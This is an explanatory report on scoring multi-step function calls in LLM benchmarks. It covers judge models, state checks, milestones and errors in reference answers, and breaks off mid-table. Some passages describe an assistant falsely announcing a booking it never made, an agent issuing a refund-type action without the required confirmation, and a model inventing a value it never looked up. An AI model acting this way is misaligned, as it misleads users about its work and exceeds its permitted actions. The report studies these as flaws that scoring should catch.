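# Scoring multi-step function calls with a judge model, and checking the judge

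## What multi-step function calling is and why scoring it is hard

Function calling, also known as tool use, is how a large language model gets other software to do something, such as look up a flight or issue a refund. The model writes a structured request that names a function and gives values for its arguments. The application runs the function and sends back the result. Function-calling benchmarks test whether models write correct requests. Many of their tasks take several requests, some of which need the result of an earlier one. There is usually more than one way to write a correct request, so some benchmarks use a second language model, the judge, to compare a model's request with the benchmark's reference answer. How far the scores can be trusted depends on how often the judge is wrong, and on whether it tends to accept wrong requests or reject correct ones.

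### Calls, steps and turns

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides the exchange between application and model into five stages. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of functions. The model replies with a function call, the application runs the code and sends back the output, and the model then either answers the user or issues more calls. The model runs no code itself and relies on each function's schema, a machine-readable description of the function's name, purpose, parameters and their types, and which parameters are required. A schema may also set defaults.

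In OpenAI's example, a weather function takes a `location`, which is free text, and `units`, which must be either celsius or fahrenheit. OpenAI offers a "strict mode" that reliably makes calls fit the schema. This is useful, but a call that fits the schema can still be wrong, for example if it requests the weather in Sydney when the user asked about Melbourne.

*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 travel tasks that use 43 functions from Booking.com. The example task used to explain its annotation shows most of what makes multi-step function calls hard to score. A user wants the best flight from Sydney to Melbourne for a friend on 15 December 2024. The friend also needs a hotel within 10 km of Fitzroy Gardens for one night, and a taxi from the airport to the hotel an hour after the plane lands. The paper gives the correct calls for the first two steps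 and explains the taxi in words.

| Step | Call | Main arguments | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Search_Flight_Location` | Sydney | nothing |
| 1 | `Search_Flight_Location` | Melbourne | nothing |
| 1 | `Location_to_Lat_Long` | Fitzroy Gardens, Melbourne | nothing |
| 2 | `Search_Flights` | from `SYD.AIRPORT` to `MEL.CITY`, 15 December, best first | identifiers from both flight-location lookups |
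| 2 | `Search_Hotels_By_Coordinates` | latitude −37.81, longitude 144.98, radius 10, 15 to 20 December | coordinates of the gardens |
| Later | Taxi calls | pick-up airport, pick-up time, hotel | the chosen flight and the chosen hotel |

A step is one round in which the model issues one or more calls and receives their results. The three lookups in step 1 need only the user's message, so they can run in parallel. The flight search has to come later because it takes identifiers like `SYD.AIRPORT`, and the user supplied only city names. The taxi call comes last because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, the best flight may not land at Melbourne Airport (the lookup also returned Avalon and Essendon Fields), so the model cannot say where the taxi should go until it has the flight. GPT-4o, which produced the first draft of the calls, mistakenly looked up "Melbourne Airport" for the taxi in step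 1, before it had searched for flights, and the annotators removed the call.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, write such a task as a directed graph. Each call is a node, and an arrow runs from one call to another when the second depends on the result of the first. The arguments of a dependent call are then a function of the user's request *x* and the outputs *o* of the calls it depends on:

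$$a_j = \phi_j(x, o_{i_1}, \dots, o_{i_m})$$

In the Melbourne task, the graph has parallel flight and hotel branches that meet at the taxi. The longest chain of arrows sets the minimum number of steps, however many calls a model makes in each step. The average ComplexFuncBench task takes 5.07 calls in 3.26 steps along the shortest path the annotators could find.

"Turn" usually means one user message and everything the model does before the next user message, so the whole Melbourne task is a single turn with several steps. But Anthropic's developer documentation page *Parallel tool use* uses "assistant turn" for what this report calls a step. According to Anthropic, calls within one step have no order, so the application can run them in any sequence, and its model Claude sends dependent calls in separate steps. Claude occasionally puts two dependent calls in the same step by mistake, and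 sends the second one again after an error comes back. Because calls within a step have no order, a scorer that compared them by position would wrongly fail a model for looking up Melbourne before Sydney.

Such comparisons usually use a reference call, which is the call that annotators recorded as correct at a given point. Papers also call it a "golden" or "ground-truth" call. Annotators make mistakes, so some references are wrong. The hotel search in the table runs to 20 December, although the user asked for one night. The later date is apparently left over from the first version of the request, which described a trip from 15 to 20 December. A model that searched for 15 to 16 December would do what the user wanted but would not match the reference.

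### From single calls to complex ones

Early benchmarks mostly tested one call at a time. *API-Bank* (2023) separated requests that need one call from those that need several, but most of its tasks involve just one. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, tested whether a model could pick the right API from 1,645 machine-learning APIs, and considered only single calls. A few months later, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, built ToolBench from 16,464 real APIs, with tasks that combine several tools. Because the APIs change over time and a task has no limit on possible solution paths, they replaced fixed references with ChatGPT's judgment of whether a run had succeeded. ChatGPT's verdicts agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which began in 2024, again used reference calls and fixed code. Its first version had a "parallel"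 category for several independent calls and a "multiple" category that, despite its name, asks for one call but offers several functions to choose from. Version 3 added sequential calls and conversations with several user turns in September 2024, according to the changelog of the Gorilla project, which runs the leaderboard. Each user turn in these conversations has its own list of reference calls, and *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) counts 1,142 reference calls over 734 turns in the basic multi-turn category. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, describe the field as generally moving from the correctness of calls to end-to-end success in interactive settings.

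ComplexFuncBench appeared in January 2025. Zhong and colleagues define complex function calling by five features:

1. several steps within a single turn;
2. constraints that the user sets;
3. parameter values that the model has to work out from implicit information;
4. long parameter values;
5. a long context, up to 128k tokens.

The constraints in the Melbourne task are the 10 km radius and the "best" flight. The pick-up time is not stated, so the model must take the landing time from a search result and add an hour. Long values are most common in the flight and car-rental tasks, where some approach 600 characters. Often these are opaque strings, such as the token that identifies a particular flight, and the model has to find the right one in an earlier result and copy it exactly. The search results also account for much of the long context. Zhong and colleagues cut most of the search-result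 text from the printed example to keep it readable.

### Why comparing two calls is hard

Function calling had no standard benchmark before the Berkeley leaderboard. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a shortage of diverse, realistic functions and the difficulty of telling when a call is valid.

The obvious scorer compares the model's call with the reference character by character. It never passes a call that differs from the reference, but it also fails many correct ones. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "NY" and "New York". They also describe a hotel search that leaves out `adults=1` when the schema already sets the default to 1, so both versions return the same hotels. The scorer would also fail a flight search for listing the destination before the origin if the reference had them the other way round, even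 though order doesn't matter when each value is labeled with its parameter's name.

A programmatic scorer, which applies fixed rules without a language model, can handle some of this by sorting the arguments and filling in the defaults. For Gorilla, Patil and colleagues parsed each call into a syntax tree and compared only the arguments they had marked as relevant, so an optional `pretrained=True` did not affect the score. This works for a small set of functions that someone has reviewed by hand. It does not help much with free text, since nobody can list in advance every way to write the name of a city or a museum.

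Loosening the rule isn't safe either. An optional argument may carry something the user asked for, so leaving out `adults` is harmless for one guest but wrong for two. Names are harder to handle, because a one-word difference can matter in one pair and not in another. In the raw data behind the Melbourne task, the lookup for Melbourne returned both `MEL.AIRPORT`, "Melbourne Airport", and `MLB.AIRPORT`, "Melbourne International Airport". The second is in Florida, according to the coordinates in the taxi lookup. Zhong and colleagues count "Narita International Airport" and "Tokyo Narita International Airport" as equivalent, though those names also differ by one word. A rule based on the number of extra words would therefore either accept both pairs or reject both.

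Sydney has the same problem because there is another Sydney in Nova Scotia, and GPT-4o's draft searched for flights to Melbourne from that one. The annotators deleted the wrong airports from the recorded results, which fixes the problem in this task, but other function-calling tasks can still have it.

Hotel searches can go wrong just as easily. A search for New York can return separate location identifiers for downtown, the airports and various attractions. If the model passes on an airport's identifier, it gets hotels near that airport. The call fits the schema, so the API returns no error and nothing in the exchange signals a mistake. A single missing character can also misplace a search that uses coordinates. If a model drops the minus sign from the latitude of Fitzroy Gardens, the search moves to the open Pacific, a few hundred kilometres east of Japan.

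A scorer has to be lenient about wording and strict about identifiers, and it has to work out which applies to each parameter. Models also make many of their mistakes in parameter values. When Zhong and colleagues sorted the errors of four models by type, wrong parameter values made up a significant share for each model, and 78.8% for Qwen2.5-72B.

### A second model as judge

A language model is a natural candidate for judging whether two calls match, because it can recognize "NY" and "New York" as the same city without a rule written for that case. The judge typically receives the reference call and the model's call, along with the user's request or the conversation so far, and returns a yes or no with a short reason. ComplexEval, the scorer that comes with ComplexFuncBench, uses GPT-4o as the judge alongside two mechanical checks. The judge prompt in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity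 in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) lists three things to consider: whether the two calls name the same tool, whether their values mean the same thing, and whether they would produce the same result for the user.

These instructions leave much to the judge's discretion, and some benchmark builders try to narrow it. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) rejects exact string matching as inadequate but ties its judge closely to the reference calls. The judge may use the user's request only to interpret the reference, and it may not add requirements of its own or pass a call because the call looks plausible. The rules are especially strict about dates. An interval with two different endpoints does not match a reference that gives a single day.

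A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong call, such as one with `MLB.AIRPORT` where the friend needs `MEL.AIRPORT`. It makes a false rejection when it fails a correct call, such as one with "Melbourne, Australia" where the reference has "Melbourne". False acceptances raise the tested model's score unfairly, and false rejections lower it. A false rejection can also affect later steps, because ComplexEval returns an error message for a rejected call instead of the recorded result. The model then lacks the identifier that its next call needs, unless it tries again and the judge accepts the second attempt.

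Such errors happen even on cases that look simple. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a car-rental task from ComplexFuncBench in which the model under test had correctly asked for the details of vehicle 657356933. They showed four judges the conversation with the search result cut from 8,560 characters to its first 1,000, as applications often do to save space. The identifier was at character 2,946, past the cut, and all four judges rejected it. In another test, they hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, and all four judges ranked the wrong value higher.

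Those judges had no reference call, so their job was harder than GPT-4o's in ComplexEval. When Ma and colleagues added a note stating the expected identifier and where it came from, all four judges accepted the vehicle. This is encouraging for benchmarks with good references, but less so for the Melbourne task as printed, where a judge that follows the reference would fail a model for booking the friend one night instead of five.

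## Deciding what counts as a successful run

People building a benchmark first have to decide whether the judge should compare calls at all. A user who wants a hotel cares about the booking and may not mind if the model searched twice. In the following invented run, a user asks an assistant to book the cheapest hotel within 10 km of Fitzroy Gardens for the night of 15 December 2024 and to report the price. The assistant makes five calls, then tells the user it has booked a hotel for $118.

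| Call | Function | Main arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Location_to_Lat_Long` | Fitzroy Gardens, Melbourne | coordinates |
| 2 | `Search_Hotels_By_Coordinates` | radius 10, 15 to 16 December | list of hotels; H204 is cheapest, at 118 dollars |
| 3 | `Search_Hotels_By_Coordinates` | same as call 2 | same list |
| 4 | `Book_Hotel` | H204, "15 Dec", one night | error: the date must be in the form 2024-12-15 |
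| 5 | `Book_Hotel` | H204, 2024-12-15, one night | booking confirmed |

Suppose the reference calls are 1, 2 and 5, which would have been enough. The user got the right hotel, but call 3 was redundant and call 4 had a badly formatted date. Whether the run counts as a success depends on the benchmark.

### Matching each call by its syntax

The Berkeley leaderboard's original check parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the function name and its arguments, without running the call. According to *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of language models, the check compares the call with the function's documentation and a list of possible answers. If annotators list both "NY" and "New York" for a city, either passes.

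*UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, restates the current version of these rules as a prompt for a judge model. The function name has to match exactly, including capitalization, so `Get_Weather` fails if the reference is `get_weather`. The judge then compares the arguments and gives a score of 1 or 0.

The check takes few resources because no function has to run, and Patil and colleagues report that it scales easily to thousands of functions. In a post about its collaboration with the Berkeley team, Salesforce calls it "still the gold standard for zero-shot calls", meaning calls a model makes without first seeing examples.

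The check rejects correct calls that aren't on the list. Inspect Evals' *BFCL* page includes a Berkeley question about a die that lands on six 60% of the time. The user wants the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls, and the reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. A model could instead calculate the odds of exactly 15 rolls that are not sixes, with `k=15` and `p=0.4`. Both calls return about 0.13%, but a comparison of arguments would reject the second.

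This question comes from a category in which the scorer runs the call and compares the result, so either call should pass. *ChatGLM* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 59.25 on the syntax categories and 70.01 on the executed ones. The categories contain different questions, so the stricter check explains at most part of that gap.

The hotel run fails if the scorer requires the model's calls to match the reference calls one-to-one, because the run has five calls and the reference has three. A scorer that reports call accuracy would give the run 80% if it counts the repeated search as correct and 60% if it doesn't. The user got the right hotel, but neither percentage reflects that.

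### Comparing the final state

A state check looks at what the calls changed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, put a model in the role of a customer-service agent for an online shop or an airline, and GPT-4 plays the customer. The agent reads and changes a database through its functions, and has to follow a written policy. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the one that the reference actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The reward is

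$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where each factor is 0 or 1, so the agent has to pass both parts. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. To pass, the agent has to return the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look up as many orders as it likes along the way.

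The hotel run passes this kind of check. The failed call changed nothing, the database contains the one expected booking, and the final message gives the price. If the assistant had booked a second hotel, the run would fail, even though it would still contain all three reference calls.

Patil and colleagues introduced state-based scoring for the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks in V3. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a third-party evaluation toolkit, V3 checks the state at the end of each turn. τ-bench checks it only at the end of the conversation. A mistake that the agent repairs a turn later can therefore make it fail the task in V3 but not in τ-bench. In both benchmarks the expected state comes from reference actions, and some of V3's references contained errors.

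State comparison also requires each task to have only one correct outcome. If the simulated customer's instructions don't specify a payment method, the customer may pick a different card each time, and the database will differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions for each task, ran a model on it, read the run, and revised the wording until they found no more ambiguity. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and reviewed the ones with low success rates.

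Some failures may still be the benchmark's fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a search for such cases among failed airline runs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the transcript, the policy and the answer key for each run. They could attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably done what the user asked.

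The opposite error, passing a run that should fail, is easier to demonstrate. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the policy but produces the right database. In other tasks, the right final database is the same as the starting one. When a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket, for example, the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. An agent that ignores the customer also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too.

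*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench experiments, slightly fewer than the agent that did nothing. The required-text check doesn't help much, because it accepts the right figures anywhere in the agent's messages. An agent that outputs all the data passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

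Later benchmarks have added checks that make this harder. *τ²-Bench* (2025) keeps the two from τ-bench and adds three more:

- assertions about the final state, such as whether a service is connected;
- assertions about the conversation in plain language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue";
- a check that every reference action appears somewhere in the run.

Each task can use whichever of the five checks fit it, and the telecom tasks use only assertion functions. AppWorld, in which agents write programs that operate nine apps, also tests for unintended changes, according to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

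Comparing final states requires a working copy of the system, with a database that code can reset and inspect. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, call such backends costly to build and propose simulating them with language models while still scoring the final state. This makes new tasks easier to create but loses some of the certainty that makes state comparison attractive.

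### Succeeding every time

An agent that books the right hotel today may fail on the same request tomorrow, because both the agent and the simulated customer word their messages differently from run to run. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Benchmarks for writing code more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs on each task, the estimates are

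$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs on every task. Its ordinary success rate (pass^1) is 75%. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, 15 include only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any four must include a success.

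Suppose another agent succeeds in all 8 runs on half of the tasks and in 4 of 8 on the other half. Its success rate is also 75%, but its pass^4 is (1 + 1/70)/2, or 51%. Pass^k at least shows that there is a half of the work this agent does reliably, which a company could safely give it if it knew which tasks those were.

GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks was about 61%, and its pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task) was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and failed others often.

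*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers τ-bench well suited to measuring consistency across repeated runs because it scores them by comparing databases, which leaves no room for subjective judgment. If a judge model did the scoring, a drop in pass^k could come partly from the judge scoring inconsistently between runs. But repeating runs can't fix a check that passes runs it should fail. For example, an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks for every value of *k*.

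### Milestones and minefields

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, score what happens during the run as well as how it ends. Their benchmark, developed at Apple, defines milestones, which are events that have to happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. In one task the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. The milestones are:

1. the cellular setting changes to on;
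2. the agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1;
3. the agent calls `send_message` with the correct arguments, after both of these;
4. the message database contains a message with the exact phone number and roughly the expected text.

The scorer tries every way of assigning the *m* milestones to moments in the run that respects this order, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity:

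$$\text{score}_{M+} = \max_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\big(v_i, f(v_i)\big)$$

Here *f* assigns milestone *v*ᵢ to a moment in the run, and the similarity is between 0 and 1. The similarity measure depends on the data. A setting has to match exactly, while the text of a message gets a score for how much it overlaps with the expected text. If anything in the run resembles a minefield, the whole score becomes 0:

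$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{score}_{M-} = 0]$$

An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but never sends the message scores 0.5. A state check on the message database would give it 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. Partial credit helps developers find where a model gets stuck, but it means that an average score is not a success rate, so GPT-4o's average of 73.0, the highest in 2024, doesn't mean that it completed 73% of the tasks.

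The hotel run would get full marks with one milestone for each reference call and one for the booking. The redundant search would not lower the score, because Lu and colleagues report the number of turns separately. A second booking would not lower it either, unless the annotators had guarded against it, which ToolSandbox lets them do by requiring that a database not change between two milestones.

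Minefields are mainly for tasks that the agent can't complete. In 224 of the 1,032 scenarios, a necessary tool is missing, and the agent should notice this instead of making up a value. GPT-4 once invented the current time and passed it to a function that calculates time differences, which triggered a minefield. Weak models do surprisingly well on these scenarios. Mistral 7B scored 76.8 on them and GPT-4o scored 42.0, even though Mistral scored only 29.8 overall. Lu and colleagues treat Mistral's high score as a side effect of its trouble recognizing when to make a call.

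Lu and colleagues list as a limitation that writing milestones takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions. They also criticize τ-bench for requiring a single predetermined sequence of actions, with no room for the agent to correct itself. This criticism seems too harsh, since τ-bench lets the agent look things up in any order and compares only the final databases.

### Checking a computed value

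If a task ends in a number, the scorer can check that number. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduces FuncBenchGen, a program that generates such tasks. It creates functions with meaningless names like `func_yep` and connects them so that some need the outputs of others. The model must find the value of one variable. Each value is a random three-digit number. A function returns the correct output only when all its inputs are correct, and otherwise returns a random wrong one. The model is therefore very unlikely to get the final number right without making the right calls.

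GPT-5, the best of the seven models in this 2025 test, succeeded in 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions, 38.2% of those that needed ten, and 15.0% of those that needed 20. If a 20-function task were just four five-function tasks in a row, GPT-5 should have solved about 28% of them (0.725 to the fourth power). It solved about half that many, so something beyond the number of functions makes long tasks harder.

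A run can pass the check even if it makes some unnecessary calls. Maekawa and colleagues allow up to twice the minimum number. The hotel run needed three calls and made five, so it would be within the limit of six. GPT-5 used 11.5 calls on average when it solved a ten-function task.

Checking only the final number measures how often a model succeeds but doesn't show where it went wrong, so Maekawa and colleagues use logs of every call. In 79.6% of GPT-5's faulty calls, it used a variable whose value it had not yet obtained. To address this, they had each function repeat all the values the model had found so far, and GPT-5's success rate on a set of five-function tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%.

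Few real tasks end in a number that the model can find only by completing the task. The hotel's price appears in the result of call 2, so an assistant that stopped there and answered "118 dollars" would pass a check on the price without booking anything.

### Letting a judge read the outcome

Many requests have no single correct answer that code could check for, so some benchmarks use a judge model to decide whether the user got what they wanted. ToolBench's pass rate is the share of instructions that ChatGPT judges a model to have completed within a limited budget. Qin and colleagues run the judge several times and average the results.

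The meaning of a pass has since changed. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later version in which the judge rechecks failed runs. If the judge labels a request unsolvable with the available APIs, the run counts as a pass. A high pass rate can therefore mean that a model did well or that the judge labeled many requests unsolvable. The paper also found that absolute pass rates depend heavily on the GPT version.

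A model's pass rate can also fall from one year to the next without any change in the model, because the APIs it calls may stop working. *StableToolBench* (2024) reports that only 44.4% of calls to the original ToolBench APIs succeeded, mostly because the APIs were no longer available. Scores dropped a lot when the researchers deliberately disabled more APIs.

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) adds a score for which the judge sees only the request and the final answer, on the grounds that users don't much care how the model got there. This is reasonable for a question about the weather but risky for a booking, because the judge can't tell whether the booking exists. If the assistant in the hotel run had given up after call 4 and announced that the hotel was booked, its final message could have been identical to the one it actually sent, and the judge would have had to pass both runs or fail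 both.

*MCP-AgentBench*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues, has 600 requests and 188 tools, which models call through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to software. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives a reference answer as well as the request and the model's answer, and returns pass or fail. Like ToolBench's pass rate, this check uses no reference calls.

Their prompt tells the judge to focus on the core of the request, ignore formatting, and treat specific external data in the answer as conclusive evidence that the model used a tool. Comparing the answer with the reference answer should reveal most invented data, but not whether the model called a tool or used a fact it learned in training. Guo and colleagues found that models sometimes answer from memory when they should have called a tool. Reference answers to time-sensitive requests can also go out of date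 after annotators write them.

MCP-AgentBench avoids the problem of the imaginary booking by leaving out tools that keep a lasting state. Guo and colleagues explain that setting up, tracking and resetting such a state would make results harder to reproduce. The benchmark therefore covers tasks in which the agent looks things up or works things out, but none in which it has to make a lasting change.

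### How the Berkeley leaderboard combines its tests

The Berkeley leaderboard has gone from one definition of success to several, and its overall score is now a weighted average. V4, which Patil and colleagues announced in July 2025, added tests of memory management and web search. The web search tests cover error recovery and questions that take several searches. V4 also added a test of how sensitive models are to changes in format, but this test does not count toward the overall score.

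The weights below come from EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page, which also shows sample output from a trial run of qwen-plus. The run used only ten questions in each of the 22 tasks, which is too few to rank the model but enough to show how the weights work.

| Category | What it tests | Weight | Sample score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | web search and memory | 40% | 35.8 | 14.3 |
| Multi-turn | conversations with several user turns | 30% | 37.5 | 11.3 |
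| Live | calls to functions contributed by users and companies | 10% | 85.0 | 8.5 |
| Non-live | calls to functions curated by experts | 10% | 85.0 | 8.5 |
| Hallucination | refraining when no function fits the request | 10% | 95.0 | 9.5 |

The overall score is 52.1. With equal weights it would have been 67.7, so the emphasis on long tasks lowers this model's score by more than 15 points. The live and non-live categories, which are scored mostly by call matching, now make up only a fifth of the overall score.

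V4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard was still the newest version listed with the team's March 2026 software release. According to the package page, when someone runs the benchmark on their own computer, the overall score counts every skipped category as 0. So a model that is tested only on the single-turn questions and answers them all correctly gets an overall score of 30%.

### Which check suits which task

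A state check is usually the best choice when the task changes something and the benchmark's builders control the database. It accepts any route to the right result, and it catches both the second hotel and the imaginary booking. Tasks that should change nothing need an additional test, such as a required lookup or a required explanation to the user. Milestones are worth the extra work when the order of events matters or when developers want to know how far a failed run got. Checking a final value works best for generated tasks, where the builders can ensure the answer isn't available halfway through.

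None of these fits the Melbourne task from ComplexFuncBench very well. The task involves only lookups and searches, so the database doesn't change, and an agent that did nothing would pass a state check. A judge could read the final answer, but couldn't tell from a recommended hotel whether the model searched within 10 km or 50 km, or for the right dates. Prices and available rooms also change from day to day, so a reference answer would soon be wrong. The calls do contain the radius and the dates, and annotators can record the API's results once and replay them for every model.

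This is the main reason call matching is still used for read-only APIs. But if a model finds the same hotels another way, such as by searching for the suburb and then filtering by distance, its calls may not match any reference call.

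## Writing reference calls that are correct and unambiguous

A scorer that matches calls needs references that are correct, and each one should be the only reasonable answer. A reference that books five nights for someone who asked for one is wrong. If two airports are equally good, a reference that uses one of them is correct but ambiguous, and the scorer will fail every model that picks the other. Writing good references takes a lot of human work, even when a language model drafts them.

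### ComplexFuncBench's three stages

Zhong and colleagues first rewrote the descriptions of the 43 Booking.com functions by hand, because the published ones were incomplete and sometimes incorrect. They then gave GPT-4o random selections of the functions and had it write 1,000 requests that would each need several of them. The prompt required exact dates and addresses, banned made-up identifiers, and set a minimum number of sequential calls. GPT-4o then attempted the requests itself, and its calls became the first draft of the references. These drafts had severe errors, and many went wrong at the first step.

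In the second stage, annotators picked 100 samples in which GPT-4o had produced a relatively complete series of calls, and a senior annotator corrected the request and the calls in each one. The first version of the Melbourne request asked for a four-star hotel and a rental car. The annotators dropped both and added the 10 km radius, the single night and the taxi's pick-up time. When several series of calls would have met a request, they kept the shortest. The team repeated its quality checks on all 100 samples until it found no errors, but the printed Melbourne example still has the wrong hotel dates.

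In the third stage, GPT-4o turned each of the 100 requests into nine more by replacing six to ten details, such as the city, the dates or the number of travelers. It had to keep the hotel filters the same, so if the original asks for a pool and free wifi, the other nine do too. All ten versions use the same functions in the same order. Junior annotators filled in the new values and deleted ambiguous results, which took much less effort per sample than the second stage. Zhong and colleagues describe quality checks only for the original 100, so mistakes in values may be more common in the other 900. They expanded the set to make scores more stable, though ten versions of one task provide less information than ten unrelated tasks.

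| Category | Samples | Average steps | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 150 | 3.33 | 4.29 |
| Flights | 150 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Car rental | 150 | 2.87 | 4.57 |
| Attractions | 150 | 2.86 | 3.60 |
| Cross-domain | 400 | 3.50 | 6.00 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.26 | 5.07 |

Taxis appear only in the cross-domain tasks, because there are just two taxi functions.

GPT-4o wrote the requests, and the annotators selected the ones it handled relatively well, which could give it an advantage on the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a slightly higher success rate (61.0% against GPT-4o's 60.5%).

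### Removing the alternatives

If a lookup returns two identifiers that both suit the user, models that choose differently will make different calls from then on. The benchmark contains recorded results for only one choice, so the annotators removed alternatives until one path was left.

The annotators first limited which functions each task offers. No task offers both `Search_Hotel_Destination` and `Location_to_Lat_Long`, because either can provide a city's coordinates. They then edited the recorded results. A search for New York returns several identifiers, and they kept only one. They left results for other cities in place because a model has no reason to use those.

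In the Melbourne task, GPT-4o's draft had four flight searches, one for each combination of two places named Sydney and two Melbourne destinations. The annotators deleted Sydney, Nova Scotia, and every airport listed for Melbourne, even the three in or near the city, which left one flight search.

This makes scoring easier but removes some of the difficulty of real use. A model that tends to pass an airport's identifier when the user wants a hotel downtown can't make that mistake if downtown is the only option left. ComplexFuncBench often doesn't test whether a model can choose between two plausible values, so its scores probably overstate how well models would do with the live functions.

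The tidying also can't remove every valid alternative. A model could search for hotels within 5 km of Fitzroy Gardens when the reference uses 10 km. Any hotel it found would still be acceptable to the user, but the radius wouldn't match. Models also plan differently. Zhong and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B generally took one to three more steps than the reference path, while GLM-4-Long took only 0.13 more on average. Some of the extra steps were probably mistakes and retries, and others may have been reasonable detours.

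Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that when a model's argument value differs from the one in a ComplexFuncBench reference, the reference is usually right. They took recorded runs by 30 models, found the first point where each run departed from the reference, and kept the cases in which the model called the right function with different arguments. Two annotators then checked 100 of the values that differed from the reference. They confirmed that 97 were wrong, found that two could also be correct, and couldn't settle one. The check left out missing calls and calls to a different function, where most alternative plans would show up.

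### Errors in the Berkeley references

In *EigenData*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (March 2026) described a system of language-model agents that generates, checks and repairs function-calling data. They ran it on the 200 base multi-turn entries in V3 of the Berkeley leaderboard and reported errors in 143 of them (71.5%).

| Where the error is | Entries affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function schema | 39 | `close_ticket` requires an integer, but the stored ticket ID is the text `ticket_001` |
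| Function code | 91 | `setHeadlights` accepts "auto" but then turns the headlights off |
| Reference calls or scoring rules | 82 | the reference posts a file's words in sorted order, but the function sorts lines |

The three counts add up to 212 because many entries have more than one kind of error. Chen and colleagues say they also looked for unclear user requests, but they give no count for those.

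In the sorting example, the reference is plainly wrong. The file has a single line, so sorting its lines changes nothing. A model that posts the unchanged text has done what the user asked, but fails because the reference has the words in a different order. In another entry, the user wants a document moved into a folder and renamed, and the reference moves it first. A model that renames it first ends up with the same files but still fails, because the scorer also checks for the text that the reference calls returned. In a third entry, a function returns tire pressures as 32.0, and a model that copies this into a tweet fails because the reference has 32.

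An error in an entry doesn't always cause a wrong score. The user in the headlights entry asks the assistant to "flip on the headlights", so most models would presumably choose "on" and never reach the bug. Chen and colleagues don't say how many wrong pass or fail verdicts the 143 entries caused, and they report no human check of the agents' findings. At least one finding is overstated. They say no solution can pass an entry about logging disk usage, but the reference calls they print would pass both checks they describe.

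Two other audits suggest how much the number of defects can differ from the number of wrong verdicts. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read 200 runs by the model MiniMax-M2.7 on V4 of the Berkeley leaderboard. The experts disagreed with 40 of the official verdicts, or 20%. That is far below 71.5%, but still enough to reorder models with similar scores. (Two of the four authors work for CoreThink AI, and the paper presents a competing benchmark.) *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) compared the code of 34 data-changing tools in four benchmarks with the behavior their interfaces describe, and confirmed seven defects. Some of these were in τ²-Bench, but none of that benchmark's reference runs reached them.

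### What changed after the repair

Chen and colleagues had their system rewrite the faulty schemas, code and references, then tested five models on the repaired entries with new scoring rules. The strictest score requires the model's calls to match the reference configuration and include the key functions, and a judge model to approve the run. People also evaluated about 40 runs per model.

| Model | Original leaderboard score | Strictest score after repair | Human pass rate |
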